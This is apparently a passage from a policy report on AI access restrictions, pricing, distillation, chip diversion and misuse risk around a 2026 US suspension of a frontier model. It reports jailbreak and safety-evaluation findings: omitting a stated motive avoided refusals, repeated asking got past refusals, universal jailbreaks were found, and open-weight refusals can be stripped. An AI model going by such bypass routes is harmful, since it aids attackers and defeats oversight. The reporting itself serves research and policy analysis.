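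Model quality also mattered, and it improved around the time of the directive. Nikkei reported that GLM-5.2 ranked fifth among about 500 models in a test with roughly 9,000 problems. Good, cheap Chinese models have gained users quickly without US policy driving the shift. *Quantitative Analysis* relays an estimate by the research organisation RAND that Chinese models' share of the world market rose from 3% to 13% within two months of the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. The platforms' June figures reflect the effects of both GLM-5.2 and the directive, which weekly totals cannot separate.

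The evidence that fear of a cut-off moves users to other models consists mostly of predictions. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-testing company Arena, told Chan and O'Brien that restricting an American model "can immediately create an opening for a Chinese competitor". Paul Triolo, a technology consultant whom Gordon interviewed days after the directive, expected companies and governments to explore models from France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere as well as Chinese ones. Gordon also reported that Japan was considering another American company, OpenAI, to strengthen its cyber defences.

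These are sensible expectations, and a large organisation could take a year to act on them. A developer can change models on Vercel's service by editing one line. A ministry has far more to change, and its traffic may then run on machines that neither OpenRouter nor Vercel can monitor. The June figures are therefore decent evidence that few engineers left American models immediately, but weak evidence about governments.

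### Developers in poorer countries

The named customers in most of these reports are American, and none of the weekly totals breaks down use by customers' country or income. *State of AI* (2026), an earlier study of OpenRouter's data, looks at regions and finds that the models available locally help shape demand. But a count of OpenRouter accounts would miss many developers in Kampala or Dhaka who download a small model and never pay per token.

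Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, provides another kind of evidence about downloaded models. When a developer retrains or compresses an open model and uploads the result, the site can record it as a derivative of the original. Munga cites more than 150,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models and 83,000 of Google's, so Qwen is clearly popular with people who alter models. But the counts do not show where those people live or how many people use each derivative. A derivative may serve a whole health system, or it may be one of dozens that a single enthusiast uploaded and nobody else runs.

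The directive also seems unlikely to have caused many of these derivatives. Anthropic has never offered Fable 5 for download, so developers who wanted to alter a model's weights could not have used it even without the directive. Their American alternatives to Qwen were open models such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, which the US government did not restrict.

Developers in poorer countries have at least three reasons to choose an open-weight model, and a restriction on closed American models affects each reason very differently.

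Price affects them most because most developers charge the same dollar rates everywhere for this kind of access. A start-up that generates 20 million tokens a month would pay $1,000 for Fable 5 and about $70 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Gordon reports that Chinese open models are popular in many developing countries as a good compromise between price and performance. A start-up that chose DeepSeek for that reason in April would not have lost access to its model when Washington suspended Fable in June. It would not necessarily need an open model, since companies with closed models also sell cheap ones. According to Vercel's figures, OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano costs a sixth of the average price per token. DeepSeek's V4 Flash is still less than half as expensive as that, at a sixteenth of the average.

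Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models in mainland China or Hong Kong, so a developer there who wants a hosted model through official channels has to use another company's. In most other developing countries, Fable 5 was on sale again by July. Mythos remained unavailable in nearly all of them, but a bank that needs Mythos to search its code for flaws cannot get an equivalent model from DeepSeek. Restricting the best model may leave such a bank with a weaker one or none at all, and it increases open-weight use only if the bank thinks the weaker model is worth having.

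Some developers, including Sunbird AI, which developed Uganda's Sunflower model, need to change the model itself or run it where the internet is slow or absent. For Sunbird's move from Qwen to Gemma, Munga cites a Foreign Policy article published on 8 June, four days before the directive. Sunbird switched for technical reasons, and both models were free to download throughout, so neither choice can have been a reaction to losing access.

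Rich companies make the same kind of choice. Nolan reports that Thomson Reuters built a document-review model on a system adapted from Qwen, to do work it had been doing with Anthropic's Claude. The legal software company Harvey trained its own model on top of Kimi K3 and found that it beat Fable 5 on complex legal tasks. Both companies could afford Fable, and both announced their models after Fable had gone back on sale.

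Lifting every restriction on closed models would make little difference to users like Sunflower's developer, who might benefit much more from another good open-weight model from Google. But Sunflower is only one case, and banks, hospitals and ministries choosing between closed and open-weight models may have different needs from a developer who wants a language model for phones.

### How much the directive can explain

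The OpenRouter figures for June give a rough upper limit on how much of the five Chinese developers' growth the directive could explain. Anthropic's share fell by 3.1 percentage points between the second and fourth weeks, or about 1 trillion of 32 trillion tokens. The Chinese developers grew by about 5 trillion tokens over the month. If every token that Anthropic lost went to them, the directive would account for about a fifth of their growth.

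The true figure is probably lower, because some of Anthropic's customers must have gone to other suppliers, and part of the loss may have been due to GLM-5.2's quality. Ramp's data give another estimate. If Fable 5 would have made up 6% of Anthropic's tokens on OpenRouter, as it later did among Ramp's customers, its absence removed about 1% of the platform's traffic, or some 0.3 trillion tokens a week. That equals roughly 6% of the growth in use of Chinese models. This estimate could be too low, since the engineers who use OpenRouter may be keener on new models than the average business.

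The estimated effect, between a twentieth and a fifth of one month's growth, is real but small, and it applies only to users of one platform. The suspension was also mild, because it lasted less than three weeks and customers could still use Opus 4.8, which was nearly as good for many jobs. A year-long ban on every recent American model would leave foreign users with far fewer alternatives and far more reason to move to open-weight models. Nobody has imposed such a ban on countries that previously had access, and we can't infer its effect from the June 2026 suspension.

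OpenRouter and Vercel already have the records needed for a better answer. They could check which models people who used Fable 5 between 9 and 12 June switched to during the suspension, and how many later returned to Fable 5. They could then compare these users with similar users who had never used Fable, who would have faced the same prices and the same release of GLM-5.2.

Fear of exclusion needs a different comparison, and the clumsy way Anthropic had to comply makes one possible. Americans and foreigners lost Fable on the same evening, but only foreigners learned that their nationality could cost them access. Suppose the open-weight share of foreign accounts' tokens rose from 60% to 70% over the summer, and that of American accounts from 40% to 46%. Then

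(70 − 60) − (46 − 40) = 4

and about 4 percentage points of the foreign rise would be due to something that affected foreigners more. Fear of exclusion would be the obvious candidate, although a cheap model that happened to be better at Portuguese or Hindi would also produce a gap. American firms with foreign staff had reason to worry as well, which would make the estimate too low.

Neither comparison would cover developers who download models and run them on their own machines. To track them, Hugging Face would have to publish weekly downloads by country, including for the weeks around 12 June. If downloads of all open models, including American ones, rose suddenly in Brazil or Indonesia, that would suggest developers feared losing access. A rise for GLM-5.2 alone would suggest that the model itself attracted them. Someone would still have to ask developers why they switched, because download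 counts don't show whether the reason was price, a suspension or a need for a model that works in Yoruba.

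## Whether access tiers can be kept apart

Users who switch to an open-weight model break no rule, but others get the restricted model itself through somebody who has access. Traders shipped packs of GSK's discounted HIV medicines to Belgian pharmacies, and customs officers could have looked for them. A hosted model doesn't have to be shipped. People instead share accounts, train another model on its answers, or obtain chips that restricted countries may not buy.

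Most of this traffic also has a different motive from parallel trade in medicines. Traders took medicines out of Africa because they were cheaper there, whereas AI access leaks mainly into China because companies such as Anthropic will not sell it there.

### How much AI prices differ between countries

Consumer subscriptions cost less in some poorer countries. OpenAI launched a cheap plan called ChatGPT Go in India in August 2025 and in Indonesia the next month, then brought it to the United States in January 2026. Google's AI Plus plan also started in Indonesia, at about $4.50 a month, and later cost $7.99 in the United States.

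| Country | ChatGPT Go at launch, per month | GDP per head, 2024 | A year's subscription as a share of GDP per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 399 rupees (about $4.50) | about $2,700 | 2.0% |
| Indonesia | 75,000 rupiah (about $4.50) | about $4,900 | 1.1% |
| United States | $8 | about $86,000 | 0.1% |

Indians therefore paid 56% of the American price on about a thirtieth of the income. If prices fell with income at that rate everywhere, a country with a tenth of America's income would pay about 68% of the American price. That is close to the 71% that Danzon and colleagues found for medicines among low- and middle-income countries, though a comparison of two countries is weak evidence.

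The discount applied only to a plan with tight usage limits. OpenAI's standard plan, ChatGPT Plus, cost 1,999 rupees in India, or about $23 with tax, compared with $20 in the United States. In November 2025 OpenAI began offering Indians a free year of the discounted plan, Go. The first free years have just ended, and the number of users who start paying will be better evidence than the launch of whether the low price can last.

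Developers whose software sends requests directly to a model pay by the token, and the price hardly varies by country. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each publish one price list in dollars. The exceptions depend on where the computing happens, not on what the customer can afford. Anthropic, for example, introduced a 10% surcharge for customers who require processing inside the United States, and Alibaba's cloud has charged less for some Qwen models run in mainland China than for the same models run in Singapore. A developer in Nairobi normally pays the same price as one in San Francisco, so nobody can profit by buying tokens in Kenya and reselling them elsewhere.

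### Resale of accounts and usage

The resale that does happen gets around bans. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes commercial services that resell Claude in China, where, for national security reasons, the company offers no commercial access. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. AsiaOne's *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding tool, source says* (2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, is popular in China despite the restrictions. But there is no known estimate of total resale, and counts of fraudulent accounts include only those a provider has caught.

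Reselling discounted subscriptions in rich countries is probably a much smaller problem. An American who used an Indian ChatGPT Go account would save about $42 a year, and would have to trust a stranger with an account that OpenAI could close at any time. A discount for developers would be more tempting to exploit. If Anthropic sold Fable 5's output in India at $10 per million tokens instead of $50, an American company that spends $1,000 a month could save up to $800 by buying through an Indian reseller. Capping each discounted account's use would make this harder. If the cap were $20 worth of output a month at the full price, the reseller would need 50 accounts to supply that one company. This may be part of why companies discount capped subscriptions but not developers' use.

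Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company bans networks of accounts and can demand proof of identity when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country. It closes the accounts of people who fail the check. These measures also burden some honest users, because resellers often use credentials stolen from legitimate customers, and an identity check is an obstacle for people without the right documents.

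Controls can also damage trust. According to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Prohibits Employees from Using Anthropic's Claude Code* (2026), a Reddit post revealed that a version of Claude Code could secretly identify Chinese users. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic said the feature was an experiment started in March to counter unauthorised resellers and distillation, and that the team had been planning to remove it. Alibaba classified Claude Code as high-risk software and banned its employees from using it from 10 July. The ban cost Anthropic few legitimate sales, but customers elsewhere, such as banks, may reasonably worry that the software makes other undisclosed checks.

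### Distillation

A reseller's customer needs continued access to the original model. A company can remove that need by distilling the model, which means training its own model on millions of the original model's answers. If the company then publishes its model's weights, anyone in a restricted country can use whatever abilities it copied.

Developers also use distillation legitimately, often to make a small model from their own larger one. Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) reports that in July Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, published a letter asking policymakers not to confuse ordinary model development with unauthorised extraction. Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face co-signed it. In August Meta released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, and publicly described how it had used distillation. A Chinese intellectual-property specialist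 told Caixin Global that American companies had lobbied instead of suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation.

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote to US senators accusing Alibaba of the largest known distillation attack on its models. According to the letter, as reported in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026), the campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June and produced more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than a busy programmer might make.

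Alibaba does not appear to have answered the accusation in public. It gave Reuters no immediate response, and it had not replied to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times when the paper published Chen and Zhang (2026), *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, on 25 June. The article quotes Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, which Anthropic later accused too. Tian attributed the charge to "technological hegemony anxiety" and called distillation a common technique. China's commerce ministry has rejected similar allegations, but its statement concerned Moonshot's Kimi K3. According to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that the practice is widespread in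 both countries.

In September Anthropic published much larger figures and accused seven Chinese companies in all. The totals it gave for five of them cover periods of different lengths, so the daily averages in the last column are easier to compare.

| Company | Exchanges that Anthropic attributes to it | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
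| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Z.ai | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The two figures for Alibaba overlap. Even if every exchange counted in the June letter took place in May or early June, more than 122 million exchanges remain for the eight weeks after 5 June, or about 2.2 million a day, over three times the rate in the letter. Either the campaign grew after Anthropic detected it, or Anthropic later traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba. Anthropic says that when it banned one large group of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

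Only Anthropic can see the logs behind these numbers, and it wants Congress to punish such campaigns with tighter chip controls. The general accusation has some outside support. In September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, in a joint advisory. But according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the advisory's charge against Alibaba concerned late 2025, so it doesn't support the figures for this spring. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, and a Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations.

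It is much less clear how far distillation has improved Chinese models. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in April that distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. Anthropic says that its own experiments produced large gains from fewer exchanges than these companies collected. The advisory claims that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Fable had been on sale for less than three weeks in total when K3 came out on 16 July. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers late in training, though they can hardly explain most of K3's abilities.

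Charging poor countries less would probably make little difference to distillation. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens of output at $25 per million, the total would have been about $7.5 million at full price. Long tasks would cost several times as much, but a company of Alibaba's size could afford them. Alibaba used false accounts because Anthropic would not sell to it.

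Vetted access has held up better than general sale. Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. Fable 5's safeguards also led Z.ai's staff to give up on copying its cyber skills. They turned instead to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, whose safeguards they judged to be weaker. One company's defences may therefore just shift the copying to a competitor's models.

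Anthropic has built filters that detect extraction, and Claude now gives users a summary of its reasoning instead of the full version. The summary is less useful for training another model, but it also makes it harder for an honest developer to see why Claude made a mistake. The American agencies suggest that providers also subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web objects that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way to know.

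A filter meant to catch distillers could also affect many legitimate customers. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, 25,000 of them belonging to distillers, and its filter catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 0.5% of the rest. It would flag 22,500 distillers and nearly 50,000 legitimate customers. The provider could reduce the harm by asking for proof of identity before changing any answers, but this would also warn the distillers.

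Customers of the accused companies may have lost privacy too. According to Anthropic, Moonshot silently passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and showed the customers Claude's answers as if they came from Moonshot's model, Kimi. Some requests contained passwords and confidential company data. If the account is right, some people who thought they had chosen a Chinese model were using an American one that Anthropic refuses to sell in China.

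### Diverted and rented chips

Chips are physical goods, so their diversion looks the most like parallel trade. A buyer in a permitted country imports them and sends them on to China, and the middleman keeps the difference between the official price and what a Chinese company will pay. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in the previous year, with 140,000 as its central figure. The wide range reflects how little is known about the scale of smuggling. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that Nvidia made $12 billion in deals with the company Megaspeed and that some of the chips may have gone to China. The $12 billion is the value of all the deals, so it is not an estimate of diversion.

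A Chinese company can also get computing power it could not import by renting chips in a data centre abroad. The chips stay where the exporter sent them, so customs inspectors find nothing wrong.

Data-centre operators will bear much of the cost of the November 2026 chip rule, which targets this kind of renting, because they now have to find out who ultimately owns each customer. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule combines the computing power of data centres that work together, and that it still applies if an operator takes on Chinese customers long after buying the chips. Operators that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Indonesian operators need a licence for new chips even if they have no Chinese customers, so local hospitals and start-ups that have diverted nothing may wait longer and pay more to rent from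 them.

These controls also become less effective if China can make enough of its own chips. Fortune (2026) reported that Huawei showed a new AI computing system in July and that Moonshot, a Huawei partner, had not disclosed which hardware it used for Kimi K3.

### What the comparison with medicines implies

The economics of medicines partly applies to AI, since an AI company also gains from any customer in Jakarta who pays more than the cost of serving them. The free credits that AI companies give to start-ups and researchers are much like the confidential rebates that Danzon and Towse proposed. Credits leave the public price unchanged, belong to one account and can expire. A company could offer them to Kenyan developers without publishing a low price that American customers could demand. External reference pricing is also a smaller threat than in medicine, because many governments set the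 prices of patented drugs but they do not set the price of ChatGPT.

Resale should be less of a threat to poor-country discounts for AI than for medicines. A drug company loses control of a packet when it sells it, but an AI provider can limit how much a discounted customer uses and close an account that somebody resells. It should be able to stop resale long before a quarter of its rich customers have switched to resold accounts, which is roughly when the seller in the medicine example abandoned the poor country. Determined buyers such as Alibaba can get past these controls for months, but a household that would save $42 a year has little reason to try.

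The cost of computing limits how far AI companies can discount access. Generic lenacapavir can sell for 99.9% less than the drug's American list price because the injections cost so little to make. But if serving a ChatGPT Go subscriber took $3 of computing a month, OpenAI could cut the $8 price by no more than 62.5% without losing money on each subscriber. The limit is tighter when chips are scarce, because discounted answers then use chips that could have served customers paying full price. Computing gets cheaper, so the lowest sustainable price for a given ability falls every year. Deep discounts are therefore most likely to last on older or smaller models and least likely to last on the newest model, which a bank searching for software flaws would want.

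**Competitors that arrive within months.** Abbott's HIV medicine went seven years without a cheaper generic, whereas Anthropic expected other companies to match Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Buyers in poor countries may therefore get a low price from a competitor before the original seller offers a discount, if they can accept a similar model. However, the competitor may not be as cheap as DeepSeek. Bank of America analysts cited by Fortune say Kimi K3 costs more than any earlier Chinese model and about half as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

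Fast copying also revives Danzon and Towse's worry about who pays for research. In *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026), Jay Ritter, an expert on stock-market listings, says distillation could make investors doubt Anthropic's future profits. Shinichi Takayanagi of Boston Consulting Group told Nikkei Asia that cheap open models could push American companies to cut prices, invest too little and neglect safety. A company with only a few months to earn back its costs will concentrate on the customers who pay most. It may still offer discounts to win users in a large market like India, but it has no reason to if those users will leave for the next cheap model, and it has little reason to in a small country like Togo.

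**Danger to other people.** Somebody who buys a diverted HIV medicine in Belgium costs GSK money and may deprive a patient in Senegal, but taking the medicine does not endanger others. Some medicines are exceptions, such as antibiotics, whose overuse breeds resistant bacteria. If an AI model can attack software, a single malicious customer could do more damage than all the discounted sales would earn. The provider or its government may therefore refuse to serve a whole country at any price.

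When a provider does agree to sell, it has to check its customers, and the check costs about as much for a poor customer as for a rich one. Suppose the check costs $20 and each subscriber uses $3 of computing a month. An American ChatGPT Go subscription then leaves OpenAI $5 a month, which covers the check in four months. An Indian subscription leaves $1.50 a month, so covering the check takes more than 13 months. A translation service can skip the check and stay cheap, but a government or donor would probably have to pay for the checks if access to a Mythos-class model were discounted.

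## Whether unequal access raises the risk of misuse

Access restrictions may reduce misuse, most simply because a provider that checks its customers will reject some criminals. But some of the people it rejects will turn to an open-weight model, which has weaker safeguards and no provider monitoring its use. Restrictions also shut out defenders, such as hospital engineers who want to use the model to find flaws in their own software. Nobody has measured all three effects for the same restriction, though researchers have tested several of the factors they depend on.

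### When cutting off a model backfires

An illustration with invented numbers shows how a restriction can increase the risk from attackers. Suppose that 30% of would-be misusers use an open-weight model and 70% use a closed one. The closed model has a capability of 1, and its safeguards fail 10% of the time. The open model has a capability of 0.8, and its safeguards fail 90% of the time. Multiplying share, capability and failure rate for each group, then adding the results, gives a rough index of risk:

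(0.3 × 0.8 × 0.9) + (0.7 × 1 × 0.1) = 0.216 + 0.070 = 0.286

If the provider cuts off the closed model and a share s of all would-be misusers ends up on the open one, the index becomes 0.72s. That is lower than before only if s is below about 40%. Since 30% were already using the open model, the cut-off backfires if more than about one in seven of the closed model's misusers switch to it. But the illustration has only one closed model. If a restriction applied to a single company, some misusers would move to another closed model whose safeguards still stop most of them, so the cut-off would be less likely to backfire than in this illustration.

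The assumed 30–70 split is also rather odd. Anyone who knew how often each model's safeguards fail would already be using the open one, so those still on the closed model are probably careless, badly informed or want something that only the stronger model can do. If 95% of would-be misusers already use the open model, the index is 0.689. Cutting off access to the closed model would then make little difference, lowering the index to 0.684 if the other 5% gave up or raising it to 0.72 if they all switched.

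Honest users could matter more in that case, because their money helps open-weight developers build better models. If the open model's capability rose from 0.8 to 0.9, the index would rise from 0.689 to about 0.77, even if no misuser had changed models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US Commerce Department, reports in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that revenue at the open-weight developer Z.ai has doubled every year since 2022, to $105 million in 2025. The company was worth $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and about $65 billion by mid-July, and it plans a second listing in Shanghai to raise more money. American restrictions probably contributed little to these gains, since the June directive explains only a small part of that month's growth in the use of Chinese models, and people who download the weights pay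 Z.ai nothing.

### Safeguards in open-weight models

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, as a criminal could. It gave the model 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, such as sabotage or writing attack code. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused on ten tasks that involved building a working attack on a browser component and stated no malicious purpose. An attacker may therefore only need to leave out the motive. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese ones.

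These results are a lower limit on what an attacker could get from the model, because CAISI left its trained refusals in place and anyone with the weights can remove them. CAISI is part of the department that imposed the June directive, and that department has some interest in Chinese models looking dangerous. However, CAISI published its methods and reported that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than other open-weight models.

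SaferAI, a non-profit, gave GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it. Other open models have performed no better. Moonshot's Kimi K3 attempted every kind of attack in a joint British and American test, and testers got past DeepSeek V4 Pro's occasional refusals by asking again.

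Safeguards on closed models vary too. The Next Web also reports that another non-profit, Far.ai, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the closed model's safeguards in the first illustration failed 50% of the time instead of 10%, the index would start at 0.566, and a cut-off would reduce risk unless at least about 79% of would-be misusers ended up using the open model. A restriction therefore reduces risk most when it applies to a capable model with poor safeguards, but Fable 5, which the US government cut off in June, had strong ones.

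Some Chinese developers have begun to take precautions. In August Z.ai held back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, because it judged the model good enough at finding and exploiting security flaws to justify the delay, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how vetted security partners helped with the evaluation before Z.ai published the weights under a licence that lets anyone alter them. The delay gave those partners a brief early look at the model's abilities, but it did little to protect anyone else, because two weeks is too short for most repairs and users can remove the strengthened safeguards.

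### How far open models trail

In CAISI's scores, the gap between GLM-5.2 and three closed models depends heavily on the task. The testers switched off the closed models' filters to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer would get less help with an attack from those models than the scores suggest.

| Test (score in %) | GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | Opus 4.8 (general sale) | GPT-5.5 (general sale) | Mythos Preview (vetted access) |
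|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: building attacks from known browser flaws | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF Archive: difficult hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

A misuser who switched to GLM-5.2 would lose almost nothing on science questions, but at building attacks its score was only 37% of Mythos Preview's. If the first illustration used 0.37 instead of 0.8, about 30% of the closed model's misusers would have to switch before the cut-off backfired, up from about 14%.

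Even that understates the gap for the most serious attacks. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, put Kimi K3 at 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. But K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, the worst outcome, while the best models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws. Someone who needed that ability in July couldn't have replaced a restricted model with K3, so restricting the best closed models would have reduced this particular risk however many people switched.

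Kimi K3 did better against an easier target, a simulated company network of about 20 machines used by the same testers. A complete attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. If each attempt has a one-in-ten chance, an attacker who makes ten has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. But nobody was defending the simulated network, and a real company's security staff might notice the failed attempts.

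Lower prices make repeated attempts easier. According to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a full-length run on that network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far as the others, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus.

Researchers also express the gap as a lag, the time since closed models had the same ability. UK AISI measured a lag in hacking of 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The low end comes from 70 short tasks, and the high end from a smaller number of simulated networks. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI put the lag at 6 to 7 months, using GLM-5.3 and its own index of hacking tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also includes an estimate from May of about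 four months for general ability. The hacking estimates come from different tests and models, so the higher figure in October is not good evidence that the gap has widened again.

With a lag of 6 to 7 months, a downloadable equivalent of Mythos Preview, which was announced in April, would have arrived in October or November 2026, slightly before Anthropic expected rivals to catch up. UK AISI cautions against this kind of projection because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were among the largest jumps in hacking ability it had recorded, and open-weight developers may need longer to repeat them.

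### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

AI models' good answers to biology test questions may not translate into success in the laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a study run in Massachusetts between June and August 2025. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to learn the main techniques for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that laboratories use to carry genes. Participants received training only in safety and in how to use AI models.

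The experiment randomly assigned 76 participants to use the ordinary internet and 77 to use both the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The providers' safety filters were off, which makes the experiment a fair guide to the effects of an open-weight model with its safeguards removed. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI seemed to help most with keeping human cells alive. With AI, 68.8% of people succeeded at this task, compared with 55.3% without it, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. People with AI also got further through most procedures. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range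 from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups said YouTube had helped them most.

The trial is the best public evidence on this question, but it had too few successes to rule out a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group to finish. At the rate they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it is much better evidence against a huge effect than against a moderate one.

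The models in the trial are also old. CAISI rated GLM-5.2's general ability as similar to GPT-5.2's, which came out four months after the trial ended, so anyone can now download a model that is probably better than the ones the novices used. It may still give poor advice about a failed experiment, because general ability does not guarantee skill at laboratory work. The trial also left out trained biologists, who might gain most from the models because they can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question. Many of the novices received incorrect DNA sequences and had no way to tell.

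On this evidence, restricting access to a closed model of mid-2025 quality would have stopped few novices from making a virus, and few would have become able to make one by switching to an open model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case for newer models, which no trial of comparable size has yet tested.

### Recorded misuse

The best-documented cases of misuse involve closed models. In 2025 Anthropic exposed a campaign in which Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its programming assistant, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations. Just Security notes that the hackers' tools were fairly unsophisticated and that only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Restricting access by country would not necessarily have stopped them, because Anthropic already refused to sell to China.

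Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) says Google has reported that a criminal group used AI to find a software flaw, but does not specify what kind of model the group used. There is no publicly confirmed attack of similar scale that used a named open-weight model.

A count of known cases would make closed models look worse even if most misuse happened on open ones, because misuse of closed models is easier to trace. Anthropic could find the hackers because their requests passed through its servers. If the same group had run GLM-5.2 on rented machines, the victims might have noticed the intrusions, but nobody would have had a log showing which model the group used. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) warns about what users could do once they remove GLM-5.2's controls, but gives no example of an attack.

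GLM-5.2 has at least one recorded defensive use. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, used it to help protect itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system used to stop one attack can help stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

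### Defenders without the best tools

By 2 June, Project Glasswing's first partners had found an average of about 200 serious flaws each, or more than 10,000 in all, according to Anthropic. Most would probably never have led to an attack. Just Security reports that hackers have historically exploited only 5% to 6% of discovered flaws, which would be 500 to 600 of these. The share could rise, though, as AI makes it easier to turn a flaw into an attack.

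It is hard to tell how much an organisation outside the programme lost, because Anthropic has not said how many of the 10,000 flaws a weaker model would have found. The loss may be smaller for finding flaws than for proving that they are dangerous. Axios reports that in tests by two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, GLM-5.2 matched leading American models at discovering flaws and investigating incidents, while CAISI found it well behind at building attacks. A bank in Dhaka could therefore use it to look for flaws, but might struggle to work out which ones to fix first.

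Chatham House, a London think tank, is more concerned about unequal access to knowledge than to tools. By early June, a few public bodies in Britain and the EU had or were about to get access to an advanced cyber model, and Anthropic had reportedly agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the global financial system. Most other governments and central banks had nothing comparable, and could come to depend on American companies for their security. Chatham House doubts they can solve this by siding with Washington or Beijing, because even an ally might be refused the best model in a crisis. It recommends that they share warnings and response teams through an existing network of AI safety bodies, whose members include Kenya as well as Britain, Japan and the EU.

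Small financial firms have even less protection. FinDev Gateway's *FinDev Guide to Mythos*, written for organisations that offer financial services to poor people, found it unclear whether the Glasswing members' repairs would reach microfinance lenders or mobile-money companies. The guide describes a July 2024 attack that did not require a frontier model. It hit one technology supplier to small banks in rural India, and nearly 300 institutions lost payment services. Customers could not withdraw cash, although nobody reported a financial loss.

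The first illustration can also include defenders. Suppose a restriction works against attackers, so that 35% of would-be misusers end up using the open model and the index falls from 0.286 to 0.252. Suppose also that an attack does damage only if the targeted system has an unrepaired flaw, and that half of each country's important systems would have such a flaw if everybody could buy the closed model.

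- In a country that keeps access, the share stays at 50%. Expected damage falls from 0.143 to 0.126, or by about 12%.
- In a country that loses access, the share rises to 60%. Expected damage rises to 0.151, or by about 6%.

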